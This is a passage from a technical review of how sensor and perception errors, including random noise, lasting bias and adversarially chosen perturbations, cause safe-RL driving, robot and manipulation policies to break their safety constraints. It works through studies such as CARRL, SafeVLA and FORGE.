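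The direction of sensor noise also mattered in a simulated test of a commercial driving system. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that when another car cut in, the noise caused a collision only if it leaned to the left. Work with a formal safety constraint often omits errors that persist or grow. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a spacecraft to keep clear of the object it inspects, but models its navigation error as zero-mean noise, which excludes a bias. One exception is *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a preprint that proposes constrained adversarial training for errors that compound over time.

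Persistent errors matter even more for policies with memory, which can learn to average recent readings. Averaging reduces independent noise but does not remove a bias. *VLD* (2025), on robot navigation from images, therefore uses noise in which 90% of each error carries over to the next step. The correlation between errors falls to about 0.35 after ten steps and almost zero after 50, so this noise resembles a temporary disturbance more than the lasting error of a miscalibrated camera.

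A lasting bias stays in place long enough for the controller to estimate it. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulates a system in which the relation between readings and true state drifts partway through a run while the physics stays the same. A robust predictive controller, designed to tolerate bounded errors, still nominally satisfied its constraints but could not remove the tracking error. A controller that kept updating its model of the sensor restored tracking. Such an update needs another source of information, for example a model of the dynamics, to distinguish a drifting sensor from a real change in the state.

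## How observation errors make learned driving policies unsafe

In most studies, a learned driving policy receives a list of numbers describing the traffic and the road rather than raw camera images, and the researchers add errors to that list. The policy in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) receives 26 numbers: the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel of the nearest vehicle in each of six directions. The policy in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) receives 120 simulated lidar distances, 12 distances to the road edge, the car's speed, heading and steering angle, its distance from the planned path, and ten points along the route ahead.

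The policy's actions determine which violations are possible. Wei and colleagues' policy controls only acceleration, so the car can hit another vehicle or drive too fast but cannot leave its lane. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's policy also steers, so a wrong reading can make it steer the car off the road.

### From a wrong reading to a violation

Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it stops, and the car behind brakes equally hard 0.8 seconds later. Both cover the same distance while braking, so the car behind needs a gap of 16 metres, the distance it travels during the delay. A policy that earns reward for speed might learn to keep a measured gap of 16.5 metres, which lets it stop half a metre behind the other car.

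If the perception software overestimates the gap by 1.5 metres, the true gap is only 15 metres. The car needs one more metre than that to stop, so it hits the stationary car at $\sqrt{2 \times 6 \times 1} \approx 3.5$ metres per second, or about 12 km/h. This error is roughly twice the average position error of FCOS3D, the single-camera detector described earlier.

An error in the estimated speed of the car ahead can delay the policy's response. Tracking software estimates speed from several successive frames, so its estimate lags when that car starts to brake. At 20 metres per second, every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 2 metres to the necessary gap.

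A driving policy relies on the car's measured speed both to stay within the speed limit and to decide when to brake. If the reading is 3% too low, a policy that holds a measured 49.5 km/h in a 50 km/h zone drives at 51 km/h and violates the limit at every step. The same error makes the policy underestimate its braking distance by about 6%, because that distance grows with the square of speed. At a true speed of 20 metres per second, it would start braking about 2 metres too late.

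Errors in estimated position or heading can make a car leave its lane. A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. If its estimated position is half a metre off to one side, the policy steers towards the wrong centre line and leaves only 0.3 metres. At 20 metres per second, a heading error of one degree then moves the car sideways at 0.35 metres per second, which takes it over the line in less than a second unless the policy responds to the car's changing position.

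When the software misses a vehicle altogether, the error is much larger and falls outside any small perturbation budget. If the observation has one entry for the nearest vehicle in each direction, missing the car ahead leaves its entry empty or fills it with the next car, perhaps 60 metres further on. The policy may then accelerate towards the missed car.

### Early studies with collision penalties

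Xiangkun He, Chen Lv and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore did some of the first work on observation errors in driving. In *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), they trained lane-change policies against harmful readings in simulated traffic of three densities. Their method constrains how much the policy's behaviour may change when readings are wrong, but it does not limit collisions, so it is not safe RL in the sense of having a separate cost limit.

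*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) includes a collision penalty in the reward. At 30 metres per second, a collision subtracts 0.8, slightly less than the 0.87 that the car earns for one step at that speed. The stronger deterrent is that a collision ends the run, so the car earns no further reward. The paper also adds a mask that blocks risky manoeuvres, such as accelerating when the gap ahead is shorter than a minimum safe distance.

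They tested five methods in a simulated motorway, where the policy can accelerate, brake, change lanes in either direction or do nothing. The collision counts appear to be per evaluation of ten runs. In dense traffic, perturbed readings raised the count from 4.2 to 9.9 for ordinary PPO and from 0.7 to 6.4 for SAC, another standard algorithm. The method with the mask had no collisions in any test.

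The 2022 method, which was also tested, behaved almost the same under perturbation, yet it collided 2.2 times per ten runs in dense traffic with correct readings and 1.6 times with wrong ones. A policy can therefore be insensitive to its readings and still drive dangerously. The mask probably accounts for much of the newer method's advantage, but it uses the distances in the policy's observations, so a large enough overestimate of the gap would also make the mask allow acceleration.

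He and colleagues then ran five policies from each method on a small, slow vehicle with real lidar and cameras, in an empty 8 by 8 metre laboratory space. With unperturbed sensor readings, all of them drove straight ahead. After the researchers added perturbations halfway across, all five SAC policies turned, as did four of the five PPO policies and one from the 2022 method. All five policies trained with D3QN, an algorithm that scores each manoeuvre and picks the best, also turned, but none from the new method did.

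This experiment shows how observation errors affect a policy that chooses between fixed manoeuvres. A small error may change nothing, but if it changes which manoeuvre the policy ranks highest, the car does something entirely different. One D3QN policy preferred accelerating, but under the perturbation it ranked a right turn highest. The new method's policy chose accelerating with a probability of nearly 100%, with and without the perturbation. The room contained nothing to hit, so the experiment shows a change of behaviour, not a collision.

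### Wrong readings at a few critical moments

Wei and colleagues object to studies that perturb every reading. They argue that danger in traffic is concentrated in a few moments, and that a policy trained under constant interference sees too little normal driving. They also reject the common assumption that the adversary's goal is simply the opposite of the driver's. A driver has to balance safety against speed, but an adversary meant to find safety failures should only try to cause collisions. Otherwise it may slow the car down instead, which often made policies safer in tests by Liu and colleagues.

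Their test uses SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The car must turn left across oncoming traffic within 30 steps, and the adversary may perturb at most five of them. A second learned policy chooses these steps and the acceleration to provoke. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated it over 500 runs per seed. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision for five of the seven methods.

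| Method | Type of training | Correct readings | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ordinary RL | 0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| SAC | ordinary RL | 10.8 | 56.7 | 87.0 | 90.8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | separate cost limit | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 |
| DARRL | perturbations at every step | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 |
| CARRL | perturbations at critical steps | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 |

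PPO had no collisions with correct readings but crashed in 82% of runs at the smallest perturbation budget, which left at least 25 of the 30 readings correct. Its average speed rose only slightly, from 13.0 to 13.4 metres per second, so a monitor that watched only speed would not have raised an alarm. In this later test, DARRL, a 2024 method by He, Huang and Lv, crashed in 18% of the runs with correct readings and in more than half of the perturbed runs.

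Only SAC-Lagrangian is clearly a constrained policy in the sense used so far. It was the safest of the existing methods at every budget, but its collision rate still rose from 3.7% to between 32% and 61%. This suggests that a cost limit gives some but far from enough protection, perhaps because the policy drives more carefully.

CARRL, proposed by Wei and colleagues, subtracts 1 from the reward when the car collides, which equals the reward for one step at top speed. It has a Lagrange multiplier, but this limits how far the policy's actions may change under perturbation, as in the 2022 lane-change method. CARRL had low collision rates but drove more slowly, averaging 11.0 metres per second with correct readings, against 12.6 to 13.0 for the other methods. Speed alone cannot explain the low collision rates, since SAC-Lagrangian slowed to 11.4 metres per second at the largest budget and still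 crashed in 61% of runs.

The main claim for CARRL is that it lowers the collision rate by at least 22.66%. This figure is in percentage points. At the largest budget, the rate was 61.33% for SAC-Lagrangian and 38.67% for CARRL, a relative reduction of 37%. The paper's introduction also reports a 46.1% reduction together with a collision rate of 3.67%, but the reduction is from the middle budget, where CARRL's rate was 4.40%, and the 3.67% rate is from the smallest.

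Wei and colleagues also tested CARRL against an adversary that perturbed every step. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than that of a variant trained on such constant perturbations, and its success rate was 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher for CARRL. In those runs the car presumably waited at the junction until time ran out. Waiting avoids a crash in the simulator, but on a real road a car that never completes its turn would block traffic.

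Dangerous moments are rare, but many sensor faults last, like the misaligned camera described earlier, so they are present at those moments without anyone having to time them. Five wrong readings out of 30 are also not especially few, and the adversary places them where they do the most harm. Natural errors are not timed this way, but they can still coincide with danger, for example when a waiting lorry blocks the view of oncoming traffic just as the car is about to turn.

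A limit on the number of wrong readings, like the rule that links successive errors, can only make the true worst case milder. The high collision rates in the table are therefore strong evidence of fragility, but CARRL's low rates provide little information about faults that last for a whole run.

### Speeding and battery charge under a cost limit

Fan and colleagues tested a constrained policy on one map in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, with runs of up to 1,001 steps. They derived the perturbations from recordings of safe driving, without access to the policy's networks. With correct readings, the policy had a mean cost of 0.01 per run and a mean return of 256.5. At the largest perturbation budget, 0.007, the mean cost rose to 11.93, while the return fell by less than 4%, to 246.7. Even the smallest budget raised the mean cost to 7.73, and the returns at the two smaller budgets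 were 254.7 and 255.8.

This cost counts only steps above 10 km/h, so 11.93 means about 12 steps of speeding per run, or about 1.2% of a full-length run, at speeds that may be only slightly faster than jogging. Crashes end a run without adding cost, so the figure does not reflect them. The nearly unchanged return suggests that few runs ended early, because an early crash would have cut off the remaining reward.

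The car exceeded the threshold even though the controller had a filter that corrects the policy's output to limit speed. Perturbations that used the policy's own cost and reward estimates did less damage than those of Fan and colleagues at all three budgets, which also suggests that a search with more information does not always find the worst case.

A similar pattern appeared in an earlier study of a hybrid car. Yan and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, trained policies to control engine power in a simulated Toyota Prius on a standard European test cycle of 10.9 kilometres. The reward is the negative of the fuel used, and the constrained cost measures how far the battery's charge strays outside a permitted band. The policy observes only the car's speed and the battery's charge. The car cannot measure the charge directly, so it has to estimate it from voltage,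 current and resistance.

PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 3.83 with correct readings, so it already left the band slightly. Random errors of up to 0.015 barely changed the cost, which rose to 3.85. Errors of the same maximum size, chosen to increase reward, raised it to 10.31 and cut fuel use by 1.3%, from 334 to 330 grams. A plausible explanation is that these errors made the battery appear fuller than it was, so the policy burned less fuel and drew the charge down too far.

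Random errors probably had so little effect because a battery's charge changes slowly, which lets the errors average out, as they did for the slowly responding robot in the previous section. Yan and Sun did not test a constant bias, which would not average out.

### Noisy lidar in recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya used only constrained policies. In the MetaDrive simulator, they replayed recorded traffic from two public datasets, Waymo's Open Motion Dataset and Motional's nuPlan. They trained the policies on 5,000 scenes from each dataset and tested them on 1,000 others. The cost is 2 for a collision, 2 for driving off the road and nothing for speeding. Fan and colleagues used the same simulator but counted only speeding, so neither cost covers every way a car can be unsafe.

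The study examined whether a policy drives more safely if it also receives a forecast of its next violation. A separate network, trained in three steps, supplies the forecast.

1. After each run, the software labels every state with the number of steps until the next violation, up to a maximum of 60.
2. The network learns to predict this label from the observation. It sorts the 60 steps into bins of two and outputs a probability for each bin.
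3. The software appends these probabilities to the observation, and the safe RL algorithm trains the policy on the longer list.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared constrained policy optimization (CPO), PPO-Lagrangian, P3O, OnCRPO and TRPO-PID with and without this forecast. P3O replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit, OnCRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost, and TRPO-PID adjusts its multiplier with the damped rule described earlier. For runs with correct readings, the table shows the mean cost and the share that reached their destination, first without and then with the forecast.

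| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

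Only P3O improved on both measures in both collections. On nuPlan, the forecast made OnCRPO worse on both measures and more than doubled the cost of TRPO-PID. For PPO-Lagrangian on nuPlan, the share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 9% to 21% even though the mean cost fell. The cost counts violating steps, so it can fall even when more runs include a violation.

Most of these policies were not very safe to begin with. A replay of the original human driving had a mean cost of 0.16 on the Waymo scenes, while the policies without the forecast ranged from 1.15 to 2.61. The reported effect sizes, up to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 counts as large, are also less impressive than they look. Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe the measure as a test statistic divided by the square root of the sample size. That formula gives at most about 0.3 for PPO-Lagrangian's success on 1,000 Waymo scenes,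 but they report 0.85. They may have counted only the scenes where the outcome changed. If so, 0.85 means that most of the changes were improvements, not that most scenes changed.

The robustness test added normally distributed random noise to the lidar distances and ran the Waymo-trained policies through 500 scenes at each noise level. Without the forecast, CPO's mean cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at relatively low noise, equivalent to more than five steps per run in a collision or off the road. With the forecast, it stayed below 3 at every noise level. The forecast also tended to help the other algorithms at low to moderate noise, but the benefit shrank once the noise began to overwhelm the signal.

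Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the protection to steadier actions. They compared the actions of CPO with and without the forecast at noise levels of 1% and 10% of the sensor's range. The forecast reduced the variance of the actions by 79.7 percentage points at 10% noise but only 3.5 at 1%, so steadier actions explain little of the protection at the lower level. The forecast may also have made CPO more cautious in general, since its success rate on the Waymo scenes fell from 88% to 82% when the readings were correct. A more cautious car keeps a larger safety margin, so it can tolerate more error.

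The forecast network takes the same observation as the policy, so a lidar fault that hides a vehicle from the policy also hides it from the forecast. Each prediction takes 52 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels about one metre. Keswani and Bhattacharyya consider this delay negligible, but it adds to the reaction time in the braking example.

Unfamiliar traffic was as harmful as noise in some cases. TRPO-PID had a cost of 1.15 on the Waymo scenes it had trained for and 9.70 on nuPlan scenes with correct readings. A rise in violations on a new road therefore does not prove that there is a sensor problem. On the nuPlan scenes, the forecast reduced TRPO-PID's cost to 3.25 but raised OnCRPO's from 2.50 to 4.56.

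### How closely the errors resemble real perception

The noise in the lidar test was larger than real lidar noise and took a different form. The simulated sensor has a range of 50 metres, so a noise level of 0.01 means a standard deviation of half a metre on every beam, and 0.1 means 5 metres, compared with a few centimetres for real lidar. If the errors on the 120 beams are independent, at least one beam will read more than 10 metres too short in about 94% of steps at the higher level. With real lidar, fog returns false echoes close to the car, and a dark or wet surface may return no echo at all, which affects many neighbouring beams together. Keswani and Bhattacharyya note that they tested only normally distributed noise and that realistic sensor faults still need testing.

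Fan and colleagues allowed smaller perturbations in MetaDrive. The simulator normally scales observations to between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of 0.007 would amount to 35 centimetres on a 50-metre lidar beam. That is larger than ordinary lidar error but smaller than the typical position error of the camera systems described earlier. An error of this size is therefore plausible, but its direction is not typical, because a search chose the errors to cause speeding. The direction of noise can determine whether it causes a collision, as in the commercial system described earlier.

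Wei and colleagues do not say how they scaled the observations, so their budgets are harder to judge. If they divided distances by their 200-metre detection range, a budget of 0.03 would allow an error of 6 metres. An error of 1.5 metres was enough to cause a crash in the braking example, so a high collision rate would be much less surprising if errors could reach 6 metres at the worst moment. If they scaled distances differently, the same collision rates could be evidence of a more serious weakness.

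None of the simulated tests passed camera images or raw lidar scans through real perception software, so they left out some of the most dangerous failures. The detectors on a real car can miss a pedestrian, merge two vehicles into one or, as in the Uber crash, keep changing an object's label and lose its history. The policy of Wei and colleagues receives data on the nearest vehicle in each direction, and a perturbation budget of 0.07 can shift that vehicle's observed position but not remove it from the data. The tests by He and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues also simplified the other drivers, whose cars followed a simple formula for keeping their distance.

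Of these tests, only the one on He and colleagues' laboratory vehicle used real sensors. The sensors' ordinary errors did not make any policy turn, but the test took place in an empty room, which is too easy a setting to show that such errors are harmless. A more informative experiment would compare a detector's output with the true positions in recorded traffic, then feed the recorded errors to a constrained policy in simulation. This would preserve the size, direction and duration of real errors, including missed objects, and would show how often they lead to constraint violations when they are not chosen to be the worst case.

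## Robots in simulation and on a real track

Crashing a small robot costs little, so researchers can test a constrained policy under perturbations in a simulator and then on a physical machine. Fan and colleagues did both in 2026. As in their driving test, they computed the perturbations from recordings of safe behaviour, without access to the controller's networks.

### Four simulated tasks

The simulated robots were a car and a drone, each tested on the Run and Circle tasks with undefended PPO-Lagrangian policies that Liu and colleagues had released. On Run, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot exceeds a speed of 1.5 or strays more than 2 units from the centre line. On Circle, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot is more than 6 units to either side of the centre. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, so its maximum total cost is 300. The table gives mean costs over 50 episodes for the chosen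 perturbations and 20 episodes for random noise.

| Task | Correct readings | Chosen, budget 0.05 | Chosen, budget 0.10 | Chosen, budget 0.20 | Random noise, budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.1 | 1.9 | 58.5 | 256.6 | 34.0 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 8.7 | 65.6 | 256.1 | 128.8 |
| Car-Circle | 1.1 | 80.6 | 96.8 | 124.8 | 39.1 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.2 | 54.8 | 43.2 | – | 11.7 |

At the largest budget, both robots violated the Run constraint on about 85% of steps. An error of 0.20 is about 13% of the speed limit. The jump on Car-Run from 1.9 to 257 is consistent with the earlier example of a policy that drives just below a speed threshold. On Drone-Circle, the total cost is an unreliable measure above a budget of 0.05 because many runs end early.

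On Drone-Run, reward was a misleading indicator of safety. The policy earned 1,137 with correct readings. At the smallest perturbation budget, it earned 829 (27% less) and broke the constraint on about 9 steps per run. At the largest, it earned 964 (only 15% less) but broke the constraint on 256 steps per run.

Random noise did at least as much damage as the perturbations chosen by the search in three of the twelve combinations of task and budget: Car-Run at 0.05 and Drone-Run at 0.05 and 0.10. On Drone-Run at 0.10 it did about twice as much. The noise stays within the same budget, so the search must have missed the worst case. When Fan and colleagues used the policy's own network in the search, the cost on Drone-Run at 0.10 rose to 267. The low figures for Run at small budgets are therefore weak evidence of how safe those policies are.

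### Transfer between independently trained policies

A weakness peculiar to one training run might disappear if the developer retrained the policy. To test this, Fan and colleagues used recordings from one policy to perturb another that had learned the same task separately. They tested 11 such pairs at three budgets each, for 33 comparisons.

The borrowed recordings worked about as well as the target's own, with a median cost ratio of 1.03. On Car-Circle, the costs from the two sources never differed by more than 12.5. On Car-Run, the targets' own recordings gave no usable result, probably because violations are rare there. Borrowed recordings raised the cost of one Car-Run policy from 4.9 to 102 and of another from 0 to 130 at a budget of 0.10. One Drone-Run pair failed in one direction. The study did not test transfer between tasks or between robots with different dynamics.

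Policies that learn the same task under the same constraint therefore seem to share weaknesses. A second policy trained the same way would probably be a poor backup for the first if both use the same faulty sensors.

The chosen perturbations also looked less damaging in the transfer test. Those based on the target's own recordings did more harm than random noise in only 19 of these 33 comparisons, and those based on borrowed recordings did so in 25. In the main simulated experiment the figure was 9 of 12, but that experiment used only one policy per task.

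### The physical robot

The physical test used a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot, on an indoor track. Each segment started from the same place and lasted up to 300 steps. A frozen neural network compressed each camera image into 128 numbers. The policy used these numbers and the robot's measured forward speed and turning rate to set the throttle and steering.

Fan and colleagues trained this policy on the robot itself with PPO-Lagrangian, under a limit that allowed it to exceed 0.36 metres per second on at most 5% of steps. With correct readings, the policy exceeded that speed on 4.2% of steps.

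The researchers perturbed the 130 encoded numbers that the policy receives, without changing the track or the camera. They counted how often the robot left the track, which ended the segment. Their cost for a segment is the share of its 300 steps on which the robot drove or turned too fast or had already left the track.

| Perturbation | Budget | Segments that left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
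| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Chosen, without access to the policy | 0.1 | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Largest change of action, without access (two versions) | 0.1 | 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 | 34.7% and 30.8% |
| Maximum cost, with the policy's own cost estimate | 0.1 | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Chosen, with the policy's own network | 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0 of 9 | 7.9–9.0% |
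| Chosen, with the policy's own network | 0.2 | 9 of 9 | 88.4% |

Half of the 19 segments in the third row lasted no more than about 93 steps. A robot that leaves the track at step 93 misses the remaining 207 steps, which alone gives a cost of 69%, so the cost mainly reflects how early the robot left. Because this measure counts undriven steps, early endings don't distort it as they distort total cost.

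The maximum-cost perturbation did less harm than the others, even though it used the policy's own cost estimate. Fan and colleagues explain that this estimate barely changed within the perturbation budget, so the perturbation mostly made the robot slow down.

The cost limit that the policy learned to respect did not cover leaving the track, which was the most serious failure in this experiment. Training discouraged exits by deducting 10 points from the reward. The limit on turning rate was also missing from training. The researchers added it when they scored the runs, and set it at a level that the unperturbed policy exceeded on 5% of steps.

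The evidence comes from one robot, one policy and one track, and some conditions have very few runs. The researchers collected the data at a budget of 0.1 in four sessions over two days without alternating between conditions, so a falling battery or changing light could have influenced some comparisons. Such changes are unlikely to explain 17 exits, however, because the robot stayed on the track in the unperturbed run that ended each session.

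It is also unclear what the perturbation corresponds to in the physical world. It represents a compromised perception pipeline, in which something changes the numbers after the camera captures the image. A poster on the wall or a lamp aimed at the lens might not be able to produce the same 130 numbers. The budget of 0.1 has no physical unit for the 128 image numbers.

### What a random-noise test misses

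A developer who tested this robot only with random noise would have passed it. With that noise, the robot never left the track, and its cost was slightly lower than without noise. Five segments are too few to be strong evidence, since a robot that leaves the track in 45% of segments would still complete five in a row about one time in twenty. But a larger sample would probably not have revealed the weakness either.

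Suppose a steering command responds equally strongly to each of $n$ readings, with sensitivity $g$. If every reading is off by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the errors add up and shift the command by $ng\epsilon$. Independent random errors, spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, mostly cancel. They shift the command by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $g\epsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. The chosen shift is larger than this by a factor of

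$$\frac{ng\epsilon}{g\epsilon\sqrt{n/3}} = \sqrt{3n}.$$

With 130 readings, the chosen perturbation has about 20 times the effect of noise one standard deviation from its mean, so noise would have to deviate by ten standard deviations to have even half the perturbation's effect. Such a deviation practically never happens, and the noise at the next step would soon undo it. A real policy does not respond equally to all its readings, and the ratio is smaller if a few of them dominate.

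The calculation may also help explain why noise was so harmful in simulation, since the simulated car observes fewer than ten quantities, for which the factor is at most about 5. The four-legged robot in the 2022 tests by Liu and colleagues observes more quantities. Its costs stayed within the limit under random noise but far exceeded it under the maximum-reward perturbation.

Random-noise tests are still worth running because a policy that fails one needs no further testing. In the simulated tasks above, noise at a budget of 0.10 was enough to show that all four policies were fragile. A policy that passes may still fail under errors that line up.

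Many real errors are neither independent nor deliberately chosen. For example, a change in lighting can shift many of the 128 image numbers together for the whole run. Fan and colleagues did not test such a change on their robot, but other researchers have tested something similar on simulated household robots.

### Household robots in unfamiliar colours and light

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a Lagrangian method to train one to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. The constrained cost counts events such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that is out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down a precariously placed object or touching a hot stove. When finding and fetching an object, the constrained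 model had a mean cost of 8.1 and succeeded in 64% of runs, compared with 43.4 and 61% for a model trained without the constraint.

The SafeVLA paper also claims that the learned safety carries over to conditions outside the training data. Tayal and Nambi (2026) found a less favourable result in *ShieldVLA*. They trained a policy by the SafeVLA method and one of their own, then changed the colours in the scene, the lighting or both, without adapting either policy. The table shows results for the fetching task, with 200 runs for each variant.

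| Condition | SafeVLA: cost | SafeVLA: safe success | ShieldVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 8.98 | 34% | 5.50 | 49% |
| New colours | 15.1 | 31% | 6.20 | 45% |
| New lighting | 8.33 | 32% | 6.33 | 45% |
| Both | 12.66 | 30% | 7.18 | 45% |

New colours raised the SafeVLA policy's safety cost by 68%, while its success rate fell by only three percentage points. This success rate is stricter than usual, counting only runs in which the robot reaches its goal without any violation. All of the cost therefore comes from the other runs, whose average cost rose from about 13.6 to 21.9. The success rate changed little because the extra violations occurred mainly in runs that already counted as failures.

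Lighting had a smaller and less consistent effect. It slightly lowered the SafeVLA policy's cost on the fetching task but raised it from 1.82 to 2.33 on a task that required only navigation. On the fetching task, new colours alone did more harm than new colours and lighting together, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Tayal and Nambi's own policy lost less safety under the same changes. They trained it with a network that estimates whether the robot can still stay safe, and this estimate determines whether each training update optimizes for reward or recovery. They attribute the result to the estimate becoming more conservative under unfamiliar images and steering the robot into recovery. But the estimate is used only during training, so it cannot steer the robot at test time. A wider safety margin in the trained behaviour is a more plausible explanation, though the study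 did not measure margins.

The same study included a fixed arm that had to reach a target without hitting an upright cylinder. The SafeVLA policy had a cost of 13.4 on this task and Tayal and Nambi's policy had 3.5, but Tayal and Nambi reported no colour or lighting test for the arm. The evidence on visual changes therefore comes only from simulated robots that drive around a home.

### Contact force with a misplaced target

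A robot arm assembling parts can press in the wrong place if its estimate of a part's position is wrong. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained policies in simulation for three tasks: inserting an 8-millimetre peg into a socket with half a millimetre of clearance, fitting a gear between others, and threading a nut onto a bolt. The policies received the measured contact force and a position for the socket, gear peg or bolt that could be wrong by up to 5 millimetres.

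The reward included a penalty $-\beta\max(0, \|F\| - F_{th})$ for force $F$ above a threshold $F_{th}$, with no separate cost limit. The policy also received the threshold as an input, so an operator could change the threshold without retraining.

The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, adding a position error in a random direction that stayed constant throughout each trial. The error was below 1 millimetre in a third of the trials, between 1 and 2.5 millimetres in another third, and between 2.5 and 5 millimetres in the rest. The comparison policy in the table was trained without force readings, a force penalty or variation in the physical conditions. Each figure comes from 45 trials.

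| Task | Force-aware: success | Force-aware: average peak force | Comparison: success | Comparison: average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 84% | 12.8 N | 64% | 17.9 N |
| Gear | 98% | 15.1 N | 69% | 18.3 N |
| Nut | 69% | 14.5 N | 40% | 17.3 N |

The force-aware policies were gentler and more successful, but they did not guarantee that forces would stay below the threshold. In a separate test with the peg, the threshold was 7.5 newtons. If the trials in the table used the same value, the average peak force was at least about 70% above it. All these forces are far below the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand, so the danger was to the parts, which can slip or break.

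The penalty explains only part of the difference. When Noseworthy and colleagues removed it but kept the force readings and the same controller stiffness, the average peak rose from 12.8 to 16.6 newtons for the peg, but only from 15.1 to 15.7 for the gear. A policy with a softer controller and no penalty had peaks of about 12 newtons for the peg and 11 for the gear, lower than the penalized policy, but it succeeded less often. Limiting the stiffness reduces the force that a position error can cause, whatever the policy does. At 600 newtons per metre, a target 5 millimetres too deep adds 3 newtons.

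Force readings also give the policy information independent of the faulty position estimate, since unexpected contact suggests that the part is elsewhere. Without them, success on the nut fell from 69% to 40%.

The study reports success separately for each level of position error, and success generally fell when the error exceeded 2.5 millimetres. It reports force only for all error levels combined, so it does not show whether larger errors made the policies press harder.

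### Dropped objects

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies on a real robot hand with 16 joints. The hand had to move an object to a series of positions and orientations without dropping it. One policy received the object's pose from an eight-camera motion-capture system, and the other used a single depth camera on the wrist. The training reward penalized drops, again without a separate cost limit.

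Each policy attempted the same 1,200 goals, 300 per object, with the hand pointing in six directions. A goal counted as reached if the object came within 2 centimetres and 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of its target.

| Object | Motion capture: goals reached | Motion capture: drops | Wrist camera: goals reached | Wrist camera: drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 99% | 2 | 95% | 3 |
| Rubber duck | 97% | 7 | 88% | 12 |
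| Knife | 96% | 4 | 54% | 22 |
| Wineglass | 89% | 3 | 50% | 51 |

The policy using the wrist camera dropped objects 88 times, against 16 for the one using motion capture. Worse observations don't explain all of this increase, because the camera policy is a different network, trained to imitate the motion-capture policy. But in simulation the camera policy reached 90% of goals with the knife and 84% with the wineglass. The motion-capture policy did about as well on the real hand as in simulation, so the physics of the hand is unlikely to explain why the camera policy did worse there. This points to a difference between real and simulated camera images.

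The increase was very uneven. The lightbulb policy was barely affected, while the wineglass fell in one goal out of six. Averaging over objects would hide this difference, as would testing only an object that is easy to hold. The researchers also trained a filter that corrects the policy's actions, which cut the drops to 4 and 46.

### What the manipulation studies leave out

Much of the research on manipulation policies under disturbance measures only task success. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) cites benchmarks that vary the camera's viewpoint, the lighting and the sensor noise, and notes that corrupted images can greatly reduce performance. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) tested surgical policies with deliberate changes to the camera image, some of which looked like natural variation,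 and human observers took seconds to notice them.

A lower success rate is weak evidence of danger, because a robot arm can fail a surgical task by freezing without pressing on anything, or complete it after pressing too hard. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations designed to reduce reward did not make their robots less safe, so a test that searches for task failures can miss the errors that cause injuries.

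Research on constrained robot hands has mostly studied questions other than robustness to observation errors. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) trained a simulated hand to stay inside a cylindrical boundary while it approached an object. The policy broke the boundary less often than one trained without the constraint. The researchers varied the boundary's radius, the cost limit and the penalty per violation, but their conclusions do not cover incorrect sensor readings. If the boundary is centred on the object, a camera that misplaces the object by 4 centimetres shifts the boundary by the same distance. A policy that stays 1 centimetre inside the shifted boundary can then be 3 centimetres outside the correct one.

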